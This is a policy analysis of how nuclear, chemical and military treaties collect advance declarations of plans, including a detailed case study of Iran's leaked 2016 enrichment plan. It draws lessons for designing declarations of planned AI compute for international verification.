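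Some of the American entries are very specific. One describes the reactor maker Westinghouse adapting its fuel for a reactor in Ukraine, and gives the start and end dates, the address of the Ukrainian partner in Kyiv, and the aim of making the fuel compatible with a competitor's. A government can evidently collect this kind of detail from a private company and prepare to hand it over. However, these entries describe research, and the research clause requires locations while the plans clause does not, so they are poor evidence of how much states write about their plans.

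The US declaration shows how quickly such documents can go out of date. Several entries belong to the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a Bush administration programme that included work towards commercial reprocessing in the United States. The entries describe the situation on 3 November 2008, the day before Obama was elected, but the declaration is dated 5 July 2009. In late June 2009, the Department of Energy had announced that it was no longer pursuing domestic commercial reprocessing. Although the declaration described the research accurately, an analyst who read nothing else would have thought the country was still heading towards commercial reprocessing.

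The IAEA could probably publish some figures about the plans without revealing their contents, such as how many name a site or how many annual updates are "null declarations". *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, uses that term for a report of no change. A few such counts would be better evidence than everything else in this section. A body that received compute plan declarations could agree to publish similar counts from the start. This would work well with a hundred parties, but if there were only two, each could work out the other's answers from the figures.

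### What states say about preparing them

Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, surveyed twenty states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, about their experience with the Protocol. The states ranged from those with large nuclear industries to those with almost none. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) reports that only one state described the ten-year plans as challenging, but does not give the state's reason.

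Other declarations caused more trouble. The most common specific complaint was about declaring research, because officials had to work out which university projects counted and who should report them. Four states had difficulty with export reports. Some states had trouble deciding where a nuclear site ended and which buildings belonged to it.

The lack of complaints is consistent with both vague and detailed plans. A state that sends one general sentence each year has no reason to complain about the work. A state that prepares a detailed plan might well complain if it has to write to every company in its nuclear industry, reconcile the answers and check them with three ministries, but it would have less reason to if a single ministry already had the details on file. The survey can't show which kind of plan states submitted, because Rockwood asked them about their difficulties and did not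 examine what they had sent.

In the survey, Euratom told Rockwood that information from the Protocol gives it a wider knowledge of nuclear programmes, which helps it plan its safeguards work strategically. This is close to one of the original reasons for requesting ten-year plans. But Euratom was describing all the information together, and under the European version of the Protocol its member states, not Euratom, are responsible for declaring plans. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from other declarations.

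American laboratories have seen the process directly while helping other governments prepare their declarations. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, found that many countries needed help identifying what they had to declare, contacting the people who knew about it, and collecting and reviewing the information. For example, a government might keep excellent records of the fuel in its research reactor but not know that a university laboratory was studying the fuel cycle.

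At a typical workshop for states preparing their first declaration, officials search company websites, news reports and scientific papers for activities in their own country. They run each activity through a program that asks yes-or-no questions to determine whether it must be declared, then type the results into the IAEA's reporting software. By the end they have a draft, which their government still has to check and approve.

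This is a sensible way to find a forgotten laboratory. It works less well for ten-year plans, because an official who learns about a plan from a newspaper may declare only what the newspaper reported, which the IAEA's analysts can read for themselves. Kovacic and colleagues advise officials to contact the organisations they find, and most of the new information would have to come from those contacts. The same would be true of data centers. A ministry could assemble a respectable-looking compute plan declaration from press releases in an afternoon, but it would be nearly worthless to a verifier.

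The IAEA has offered one general judgment, writing when it revised its guidelines in 2004 that the earlier version had "generally been effective" in clarifying the appropriate level of detail, among other things. This is mild evidence that early declarations were not uselessly vague. But the judgment covers every kind of declaration, includes no figures, and appears in a document addressed to the governments that wrote the declarations. The IAEA depends on those governments' cooperation, so it probably would not have used the document to complain.

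### What governments ask operators for

National instructions are better evidence than the IAEA's guidelines of what a government is trying to collect, although they still don't show what it sends. Britain and Myanmar both use the IAEA's columns for plans, and both ask for intended results, dates and locations. They differ in which plans they cover:

| | IAEA guidelines | Britain | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
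| Whose approval counts | Government offices that plan the fuel cycle | The same | Nuclear regulators |
| Plans awaiting approval | Left out | Included in the operators' flowchart | Left out |
| Uranium mining | Included | Included | Not among the listed stages |

Britain's request is the broadest. Under ONR's flowchart, an operator must declare a plan if it involves activities relevant to the civil fuel cycle in the next ten years, will affect the fuel cycle of Britain or another state, and has been approved by the authorities or is waiting for approval. The flowchart goes further than the Protocol, whose clause covers only approved plans.

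The difference could affect when the IAEA learns of a new plant. Suppose a company applies for approval of a fuel plant and receives it two years later. Under the clause, the government does not have to tell the IAEA about the plant until it is approved. Under the flowchart, the company should report the plant to the regulator, ONR, while the application is pending. The guide does not make clear whether ONR would then pass the plan on at once or hold it until the authorities approve it. The guide's detailed explanation of the form again covers only approved plans.

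Either way, this arrangement helps a regulator avoid surprises. A government that had to declare planned AI compute could similarly require developers to report large data centers when they apply for a grid connection, then include each project in its international declaration once it reached the stage the agreement specified. The national authority would know about more projects than it declared, and it would not have to compile the declaration from scratch each spring.

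Unlike most of Britain's other declarations, its ten-year plan also covers its own civil fuel cycle when there is no connection to a state without nuclear weapons. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain generally declares fuel-cycle research or specialised manufacturing only if there is some such connection. ONR still wants declarations to meet the IAEA's expectations without "excessive or unnecessary reporting".

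The British guide contains fictional sample plans. One describes two 1,300 MW boiling-water reactors planned for Calorica, in western England, with construction of the first to begin by February 2025. It adapts the IAEA's example of a power station in the fictional country of Ruritania, changing the location to England and making the dates exactly twenty years later. The samples show operators how much detail to give, but they are not evidence of what Britain has declared.

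Myanmar, which signed an Additional Protocol in 2013, asks for plans that the nuclear regulators have approved. This may be a loose rendering of "appropriate authorities". But if officials followed it literally, they would leave out a national programme that the cabinet had approved but no regulator had yet reviewed. A ten-year plan is most useful to the IAEA at that stage. A small change of wording in a national form could therefore delay a declaration by years, even if no one intended to hide anything.

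Under the EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999), which at first covered thirteen member states, Euratom supplies the information on uranium mines, raw uranium and exempted material, and each state supplies its own ten-year plans. This division makes sense because Euratom keeps the material accounts and governments make energy policy, but it means the quality of the plans can vary between states.

Reporting by state also splits up the plans of companies that operate in several countries. Urenco, for example, enriches uranium in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. If it planned to move capacity from its German plant to its Dutch one, each government would be responsible for declaring its own part of the move, and the IAEA would have to combine the two declarations. A similar problem arose with joint research projects. According to Rockwood, one participant was unsure at first which state should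 declare a project, and it turned out that each had to report it. AI companies have data centers in many more countries than Urenco has plants, so a verifier of compute plans would have far more declarations to combine.

### What a declaration adds to a published strategy

The best test of a plan a state has submitted would be to compare it with the energy strategy the same government published that year. Confidentiality mostly rules this out, but one can still ask what a good declaration would have added to the published strategy.

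Britain is a useful example because it publishes so much about its plans. In January 2024 the government released a roadmap for up to 24 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, though a declaration covers only the next ten years. In May 2024 it announced £196 million for Urenco to build a plant at Capenhurst, in north-west England, to make a more highly enriched reactor fuel. The plant would have a capacity of up to ten tonnes a year, with a target date of 2031. A complete and accurate entry in the declaration due the next spring would have given the same place, capacity and date, which by then had been public for a year.

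Even in such an open country, a declaration could still add a little information. It could include research that journalists would not consider newsworthy. It could also confirm which of its many announced plans the government had approved, and the IAEA could ask the government to clarify anything unclear.

The gain should be larger where a government publishes nothing. A draft of the Hiroshima Report, a regular review of states' nuclear policies, notes that major countries promoting nuclear energy have issued medium- or long-term plans. It names Israel, North Korea and Syria as examples of states that conduct nuclear activities but have not issued such plans. None of the three had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so they did not owe the IAEA a ten-year plan, although their declarations would probably have been the most informative. I expect an AI agreement to face the same difficulty,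 since the states most willing to join would tend to be those whose plans were already public.

### Why an answer might be thin

An IAEA analyst might receive a ten-year plan containing only one line, which states that the government will develop nuclear energy in accordance with national needs. The state may have no approved plan, or it may have one and consider a general description enough. Companies may have the details, but nobody asked them. Or the government may know the details and prefer not to share them.

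The lack of an approved plan is the easiest of these to support with evidence. Of the 138 states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, only about twenty operate nuclear power stations. Some of the others are planning their first, but many have no nuclear industry, so an empty declaration from them is complete and correct. A low average level of detail across all states would therefore prove very little. Even where a plan exists, the government may not have made the important choices yet. The IAEA notes that a state may declare an authorised reactor before it knows the site or the exact type.

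The wording of the clause may also lead states to submit brief plans, since a government that sends one broad sentence can argue that it has complied. But this is an inference from the text, which allows brief plans but doesn't show that states submit them. A government might still follow the IAEA's more demanding form because an official found it easier to fill in the columns than to argue about them.

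There is good evidence that information fails to reach the safeguards authority, but most of it concerns research and equipment. For plans, the gap may often be within the government, between the ministry that draws them up and the safeguards authority that declares them. The IAEA advises safeguards authorities to set up a way of communicating with that ministry, so presumably some do not have one. For AI compute, companies would be a much bigger obstacle, because a ministry might have no record of their plans.

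The public evidence on whether states make their plans vague on purpose is mostly circumstantial. Some states told Rockwood about conflicts between safeguards and security, including the need to keep classified information out of declarations. One respondent advised others not to take "a narrow, legalistic approach to reporting", which suggests that some states are tempted to do so. Neither remark is specifically about ten-year plans, and a government that was being deliberately vague would be unlikely to say so in a survey. Iran's plan, the only one that leaked, can show what one state chose to write under unusual circumstances, but not how common deliberate vagueness is.

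The IAEA can learn more with little effort by asking the state to amplify its answer. A government with no approved plan can say so, though it would have to explain itself if a plan dated before that reply turned up. A government that was only being brief can send the site and the schedule fairly quickly. The reply will probably take longer if companies have the details, and a government that is holding back may send another general sentence. The agency still couldn't be sure, because a disorganised ministry and a secretive one can respond in much the same way, but it would know more than it did from the original answer. Negotiators who want compute plan declarations to be useful should include a right to ask such questions and, unlike the drafters of the Protocol, set a deadline for the answers.

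## Iran's long-term enrichment plan of 2016

The one ten-year plan that leaked, Iran's, listed which uranium centrifuges the country would install over thirteen years, how many of each, and when.

Iran wrote the plan as part of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal it concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Under the deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the other parties lifted sanctions. Iran also promised to follow its own long-term plan for enrichment and enrichment research, and to submit it with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirms that the agency had the plan by 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect. Submitting the plan was one of the steps Iran had to complete before the sanctions ended.

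Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. A centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link many of them into cascades. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned all limits and used the machines and material it already had. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb.

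### What Iran planned to install

The Associated Press' *AP Exclusive* (2016) revealed the plan on 18 July 2016. Two weeks later, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published the plan's wording section by section in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). An official who had seen the document confirmed that the text was accurate.

The IR-1 is Iran's oldest and least efficient centrifuge model. The IR-2m and IR-4 are several times more efficient, and the IR-6 and IR-8 are more efficient still.

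| Years of the deal | What Iran planned | Public before the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Enrich with at most 5,060 IR-1s, at Natanz; test newer models in small numbers | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | Make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors; test up to 30 of each | Mostly |
| 11 to 13 | Install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s and phase out the IR-1s; run one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s | Mostly not |

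The plan was less clear about dates. Under the deal, Iran would start its 30-machine tests after eight and a half years, and the plan puts the same tests a year and a half before the end of year 10. Together these imply that year 11 began in January 2026, but the Associated Press and the Institute both put its start in January 2027. A compute plan could avoid this confusion by using calendar dates.

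The number of IR-2ms and IR-4s depended on how well they worked. Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU) per year. For the IR-4, the rule was:

- if each machine achieved 3.6 SWU or less, Iran would install 3,500
- if each achieved 5 SWU or more, Iran would install 2,500
- in between, the better the machine, the fewer Iran would install

Multiplying the number of machines by the output of each gives roughly 12,500 SWU a year at either end of the range. The IR-4 had achieved about 3.8 SWU a year in earlier cascades, so Iran could have installed about 3,300 of them. The rule therefore roughly fixed total capacity without anyone having to know in 2015 how much each machine would produce.

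The rule had a gap for the most efficient centrifuges. If Iran improved the IR-4 to 6 SWU, it could still install 2,500 of them, for a total of 15,000 SWU. Negotiators could write a similar rule for AI chips, with the permitted number falling as the chips' measured speed rises. They would need to avoid a similar gap, because chips improve much faster than centrifuges.

### From centrifuges to breakout time

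The Institute used the plan to estimate Iran's capacity at the end of year 13:

- **Before:** 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU each, or about 4,500 to 5,060 SWU a year
- **After:** 12,500 from the IR-2ms or IR-4s, 975 from 150 IR-6s and 1,092 from 84 IR-8s, or 14,567 SWU a year
- **Growth:** 14,567 ÷ 5,060 ≈ 2.9, or 3.2 from the lower starting figure, so about a factor of three
- **Breakout time:** 12 months ÷ 3 = 4 months

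The 12-month figure was the American government's minimum estimate for the first ten years. The Institute estimated six months for year 13 in August 2015, before it had the plan's details. The plan changed the Institute's conclusion, even though the Institute was an experienced group that had already talked to American and European officials.

The four-month figure is rough. The Institute accepted that simple scaling can underestimate breakout time. It estimated the IR-8's output at 80% of a theoretical value because that machine had never enriched uranium. The plan's wording could also mean that the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades were included in the 12,500 SWU rather than added to it, which would make the breakout time nearer five months.

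The Associated Press estimated a breakout time of six months or less. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, replied that the time would not halve to six months "by year 11". He was probably right about year 11, because Iran planned to add capacity at a roughly steady rate over three years. On the Institute's figures, Iran would have had about 7,500 SWU at the end of year 11, for a breakout time of about eight months. The Institute's estimate of four months was for two years later.

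Other defenders pointed to limits that would last beyond the first ten years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is There a New Secret Side Deal With Iran?* (2016) notes that for 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. The Center argued that these and other restrictions would prevent Iran from making the material for a weapon. But the Institute's estimate already assumed a stock of 300 kilograms, and a state that breaks out ignores the limits anyway. The small stock would slow a breakout, and inspectors would probably notice a breakout early, but they would still leave only four months to respond instead of twelve.

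### Why the plan was so exact

The other governments would not have accepted a general statement. They wanted to keep breakout time at a year or more for a decade, and also cared how fast it would fall afterwards. The diplomat who gave the Associated Press the document said that all six powers had approved it. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that Toner would not confirm that the leaked document was authentic, but said that the IAEA and the six powers had "thoroughly vetted and reviewed" Iran's plan. A state can submit an ordinary ten-year plan without first satisfying any other government.

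Under the deal, Iran could make centrifuges only to meet the needs of its enrichment programme, consistent with the plan. The IAEA would confirm every year that the "nature and scope and scale" of Iran's enrichment work matched the plan. Iran and the other parties agreed on a way to measure the centrifuges' performance, and the plan provided for adjusting their numbers every eight months if the measurements changed. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, whereas an ordinary ten-year plan gives them no access by itself.

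Iran could commit to a long-term enrichment plan more easily because a single state body, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, ran the enrichment programme and wrote the plan. A government would need considerable power over its data center developers to make a similar commitment for AI compute.

Neither the plan nor the deal defined "consistent", and by August 2016 Iran was in dispute over how many spare centrifuge components it could make. The Institute feared that, after year 10, Iran would use the same ambiguity to stockpile hundreds or thousands of extra machines. The plan also stopped at year 13, after which Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, said Iran could install any number of advanced centrifuges. The Institute expected Iran to aim for 100,000 SWU a year after that, about seven times the planned total for year 13.

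### Whether the plan was binding

In early 2016 Vahid Ahmadi, a member of parliament's national security commission, told Iranian media that the plan did not need the agency's approval and "was only meant to notify the agency", according to the newspaper Financial Tribune. The commission's deputy chairman said that parliament did not know the details. After the leak, the Iran Times (2016) argued that the document was a unilateral Iranian text and not part of the negotiated deal.

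The deal's wording partly supports this view, since it refers to Iran's "voluntary commitments" under its "own" plan. But the deal also commits Iran to abide by them, and it calls both sides' measures "voluntary", including the lifting of sanctions, so the word doesn't make the plan weaker than the rest of the deal. A separate annex repeated many of the plan's limits for the first ten years, so Iran could not have escaped those limits by rewriting the plan.

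The years after that were less secure. The Institute thought it unclear what the six powers could do if Iran sped up its schedule unilaterally. They could at least have used the deal's dispute process, which allowed a party to suspend its own commitments and could bring back United Nations sanctions. But governments might have hesitated to impose such heavy penalties on Iran for installing a few hundred centrifuges early.

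### The argument over secrecy

The Associated Press (2016) first called the plan the only secret text linked to the deal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that everyone knew Iran had to submit such a plan, that the other parties had seen it, and that Congress had access to its substance. The Associated Press revised its story to say that the text had not been made public. Both descriptions had some basis, since the plan's existence was public but its numbers for years 11 to 13 were not.

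The Institute argued that the plan should never have been confidential. It found nothing in the plan more sensitive than what was in the published deal, and thought Iran had probably insisted on the secrecy. It also rejected the idea that a text becomes secret because a state includes it in a declaration to the IAEA, pointing out that Iran could have put the whole published deal in its declaration without making the deal confidential.

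The leak angered Iran's government. Weeks earlier, its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, had demanded protection for the confidential information Iran was about to submit. After the leak, Iran asked the agency to review how it gave experts access to secret documents. The IAEA replied that it strongly disagreed with any suggestion that it had leaked Iran's declaration, according to the Financial Tribune's *IAEA Denies Leaking Iran's Confidential Info*.

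The denial is plausible, although outsiders can't check it. The deal let the IAEA share the plan with all the parties, and the Obama administration had given a copy to Congress, so many people outside the agency could have leaked it. The Associated Press said one diplomat had provided its copy, and a second diplomat who had the same document confirmed it. Anyone promising confidentiality for compute plans would have to consider how many governments would hold copies.

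### How Iran left the plan behind

The plan lasted a little over three years. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran responded by exceeding the deal's limits one after another, as described in Reuters' *Iran adds to breaches of nuclear deal with enrichment push* (2019). Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing some or all of its commitments.

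In September 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced an end to all the deal's limits on nuclear research, and Iran told the IAEA that it was preparing a cascade of 164 IR-6s. This was in year 4, and under the plan Iran would not have run a full cascade of IR-6s until the second half of year 12, with at most 150 machines. In January 2020 Iran also dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges, and Britain, France and Germany started the dispute process nine days later, NEWS.am reports.

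Iran announced these steps openly, so the IAEA did not need the plan to discover them. The steps show that a precise plan is a good measure of how far a state has departed from it, but not whether comparing a plan with inspection results would reveal departures that a state was trying to hide.

### A question about reactor fuel

A less well-known entry in Iran's plans is closer to ordinary practice. In May 2019 Iran sent the IAEA an update of its general fuel-cycle plans, including research. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the update mentioned a "feasibility study" for a new type of fuel, enriched up to 20%, for a research reactor in Tehran.

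In October 2020 the agency used its right to request clarification, asking whether the work had gone beyond a study and where the next stage would happen. Iran answered within three weeks that it was modifying two rooms at a fuel plant in Isfahan. In December the agency asked what the fuel would contain, and on the same day Iran sent updated design information showing that it planned to make uranium metal.

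Uranium metal has civilian uses, including the fuel Iran had described, but it is also the usual material for a uranium bomb's core. The deal banned work on it for 15 years, though after year 10 the other parties could approve an exception for small amounts of reactor fuel. Inspectors visited the plant on 10 January 2021 and saw some of the equipment. Three days later Iran told the agency that there was no longer any limit on its research.

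This is a rare public example of a short entry in a ten-year plan leading to questions, an address and an inspection. But Iran had announced its interest in the new fuel in January 2019, four months before the update, so anyone following the news could have asked the same question. The declaration helped mainly by giving the agency a right to ask. The agency waited 17 months to use that right and doesn't explain why.

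### What replaced the plan

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It has sent no updated declarations since, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency also lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. From then on it had neither a current plan nor a good way to count the centrifuges Iran was making.

By June 2025 the programme differed greatly from the plan. Israeli and American strikes that month knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, by the Institute's count (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Iran had planned to run fewer than 4,000 advanced centrifuges even at the end of year 13. The IAEA estimated Iran's enriched uranium stock at 9,875 kilograms, nearly fifty times the amount the deal allowed. This included 441 kilograms enriched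 to 60%, potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further (JNS, *IAEA Iran blocking access to nuclear sites hit by US Israeli strikes*).

Without early notice, the IAEA was left knowing little about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The deal had confined Iran's enrichment to Natanz for 15 years, but Iran declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. If Iran had been following modified Code 3.1, it should have given the agency preliminary design information when it decided to build the plant.

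What remained of the deal then collapsed. In autumn 2025 the older Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment, came back into force. That November Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

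According to the plan's schedule, Iran should have spent 2026 installing its first IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges with inspectors monitoring the work, but the IAEA can't say how many centrifuges Iran has.

The six powers obtained an exact plan because they had something to offer in return, and Iran abandoned the plan after the United States withdrew from the deal. An AI agreement could face the same problem if one party's compute plan depended on another party's restraint or on access to chips. Negotiators might try to protect the reporting duty by putting it in a separate agreement that outlasts the limits. This would probably help a little, but Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in the same month, even though the IAEA considers the code legally binding whether or not the deal survives.

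## Advance declarations in other treaties and in AI regulation

Every autumn, about forty governments tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons how much of certain chemicals they expect each factory on their territory to handle in the coming year. These forecasts are far narrower than a ten-year nuclear plan and more useful to inspectors. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on armed forces, calls for plans up to five years ahead, and a few AI rules call for information from companies about the next few months.

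Negotiators could borrow much from how these rules work. But governments' acceptance of the treaties on chemicals and armies is only weak evidence that they would accept similar rules for AI data centers.

### A year ahead for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. The treaty therefore lets companies make such chemicals but requires governments to report on them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors.

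The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, which have very few peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, where the amounts that matter depend on the danger:

| Schedule 2 chemical | The state declares the site above | The site is open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| The most tightly controlled, such as the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
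| Other toxic chemicals | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Ingredients, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |

A forecast alone can put a site over these thresholds. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), counts a site's activity in any of the past three years or its expected activity in the next one. If a new plant expects to use 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol next year, the state must declare the plant and the OPCW may inspect it. Inspectors have no comparable right to enter a nuclear site that appears only in a ten-year plan.

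The forecast gives the site's address and owner, the building number if there is one, the plant's capacity, the total amount of each chemical, the periods when the plant will handle it, and the purpose. For exports, the state also names the destination countries. The state must send the forecast at least 60 days before the year begins, or 90 days for Schedule 1 chemicals.

The treaty also covers any further activity that a site plans after the state has sent its forecast. The state must declare the activity at least five days before it begins.

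Most of the figures come from companies, and the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) acknowledge that forecasting a year ahead "may be an extremely difficult task" for them. The British form requires a quantity for each quarter. If the work will continue all year, the company must divide the annual figure by four, so the quarterly figures are less informative than they look.

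Much of the British form arrives filled in with last year's details, such as the plant, the chemical and the capacity, but the company has to enter the expected quantity itself. This is a small protection against the careless "No change" that nuclear updates allow. A company that knowingly gives false information commits an offence.

Britain tells companies to report changes ten days ahead rather than five, which leaves officials some time to pass them on. Reportable changes include a new Schedule 2 chemical, a new purpose, or any "significant increase" in expected production. The guidance doesn't define "significant". The only quantity changes it lists are increases, so a company that expects to make less than it forecast has less reason to report the change. A cautious company might therefore forecast generously, since the treaty sets no limit on peaceful production of Schedule 2 chemicals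 and a high figure saves paperwork later.

The same habit would cause trouble in an AI agreement. If developers declared twice the capacity they expected to build, just to be safe, a verifier could not tell a secret project from the margin added to the forecast.

The British guidance applies the declaration threshold to a whole site. If three plants on a site expect to make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold, the company must declare all three, because the site's total is 125 kilograms. A compute plan declaration would need to add up the compute in a campus's buildings in the same way, or a developer could divide the campus into halls that each fell below the threshold.

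### Declared and actual production

Within 90 days of the end of the year, the state reports what each declared site did, using the same chemicals and units as the forecast, so the OPCW can compare the two. Its inspectors can also visit the site with as little as 48 hours' notice, look at production records and take samples. A routine visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and no Schedule 2 site receives more than two a year.

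So the OPCW has the data to calculate how accurate the forecasts are, but it has not published that calculation. It does publish how many states submit their forecasts on time. According to its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 37 of the 39 states with Schedule 2 or 3 activities to forecast for 2025 met the deadline. For Schedule 1, 21 of 23 states did.

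The following year was similar. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists forecasts for 2026 from 37 states with Schedule 2 or 3 activities. Two were late, Türkiye's by three days and Belgium's by four. For Schedule 1, three of 24 states were late, and Belgium was the latest, by 34 days.

States were less punctual in declaring past activities. Of the 88 that reported activities for 2023, only 68 did so on time. This is probably because the two groups of states differ, not because chemical production is easier to predict than to count. States that submit forecasts tend to have larger chemical industries and more experienced officials, while many of the others report only on trade or on less sensitive chemicals.

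These figures are good evidence that governments can collect forecasts from private companies every year and send them to an international body on time, but they don't show whether the forecasts are right.

Inspection results don't show whether forecasts were accurate either. Britain received ten routine inspections in 2024, three of them at Schedule 2 sites, and all ended without unresolved issues, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). But inspectors can find that a plant's records match its report on the previous year even if its forecast was badly off, and a wrong forecast made in good faith isn't a breach.

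The OPCW could publish the typical gap between forecast and outcome across all countries without identifying any company. National figures would be more likely to identify companies, because some countries have few declarants. In Britain, for example, only nine organisations reported Schedule 2 activities in 2024. The global figure would be very useful to anyone designing compute plan declarations, because it would show how well companies forecast when an inspectorate can check the result.

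### Up to five years ahead for armed forces

The Vienna Document is an agreement on military transparency among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Canada, Russia and the countries of Europe and Central Asia. It is politically binding but isn't a treaty. Under the defence planning chapter of the *Vienna Document 2011*, each state describes once a year, in general terms, how it intends to change the size, structure, training and equipment of its armed forces, and supplies related budget figures.

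The budget figures become less detailed the further ahead they go:

- **Coming year:** the budget, broken down by category
- **Years two and three:** best estimates, broken down in the same way
- **Years four and five:** best estimates of the total and of three broad categories, which are running costs, equipment and construction, and research

A state supplies estimates beyond the first year only to the extent that it has them. This is sensible because a finance ministry can predict next year's budget far better than the fifth year's. Under Article 2.a.(x), by contrast, a state provides the same "general plans" whether a project is ten months or ten years away.

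Under the Vienna Document, states reporting their military spending should also explain, where necessary, why it differs from the budget they reported earlier. If a government forecast 4 billion euros for equipment and then spent 6 billion, it would be expected to explain the difference to the other states, whether or not the forecast had been honest. The Additional Protocol's clause on ten-year nuclear plans has no similar provision.

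Other states check the declarations. Any of them may send questions within two months of receiving a declaration, and the declaring state should try to answer fully and promptly. The questions and answers may go to every member. A state can therefore compare a neighbour's answers with its own intelligence, which an international inspectorate often can't do. The drawback is that a state has to show its plans to its rivals. Governments might accept that for defence budgets, which many already publish, more readily than companies would for the location of their next data center.

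Compliance was noticeably worse for plans than for existing forces. By 16 November 2012, according to the OSCE's *FSC Chairperson's Progress Report to the Nineteenth Meeting of the Ministerial Council* (2012):

- 53 states had supplied that year's data on their armed forces
- 44 had supplied defence budgets
- 43 had supplied defence plans
- 4 had supplied neither plans nor budgets in the past five years

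Some of the missing plans may have just been late, because the deadline depends on when each country approves its budget, but lateness can't explain the four states that sent nothing for five years. The OSCE gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether those governments were unwilling or had no plan to send. It also didn't assess whether the plans it received had been carried out. Members carried out 81 inspections and 34 evaluation visits in the same period, but these examine troops and exercises in the field, where a five-year plan can't be checked.

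The exchange also depended on states' willingness to continue it. In January 2023, eleven months after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it would not supply that year's data on its armed forces. The Armenian news site mamul.am reports that Konstantin Gavrilov, who headed Russia's delegation to the military talks in Vienna, made the announcement in a letter to the chairman of the OSCE forum. The letter concerned the section on existing forces rather than the one on defence plans. Even an honest defence plan might have given little warning of the invasion, since it describes budgets and equipment rather than how a government intends to use them.

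In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should draw on the agreement for transparency about military AI. Its practice of requiring less detail for later years would also suit civilian data centers, but a government would first have to get the figures from companies.

### What governments have asked AI companies to report

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies tell it about large AI projects before they began. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. It covered two kinds of activity:

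- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between its machines

The second threshold is about 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 140 megawatts. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The department thought no more than about fifteen companies would have to report.

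Each quarter, a company would have listed its current activities and those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. The department would then have sent questions, including some about security and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had seven days to clarify any unclear answers.

Under the quarterly schedule, a company that decided on 16 April to buy a cluster for delivery in June would not have had to notify the department until 15 July, when the chips might already have been running. Under the chemical treaty's five-day rule, the department would have heard about the cluster before anyone switched it on.

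The proposed rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, while the rule was still a draft, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under the order. Companies therefore never filed the quarterly notices, and there is no record of how accurate their forecasts would have been. The department had run a trial survey earlier in 2024, but the law it used to do so keeps the answers confidential.

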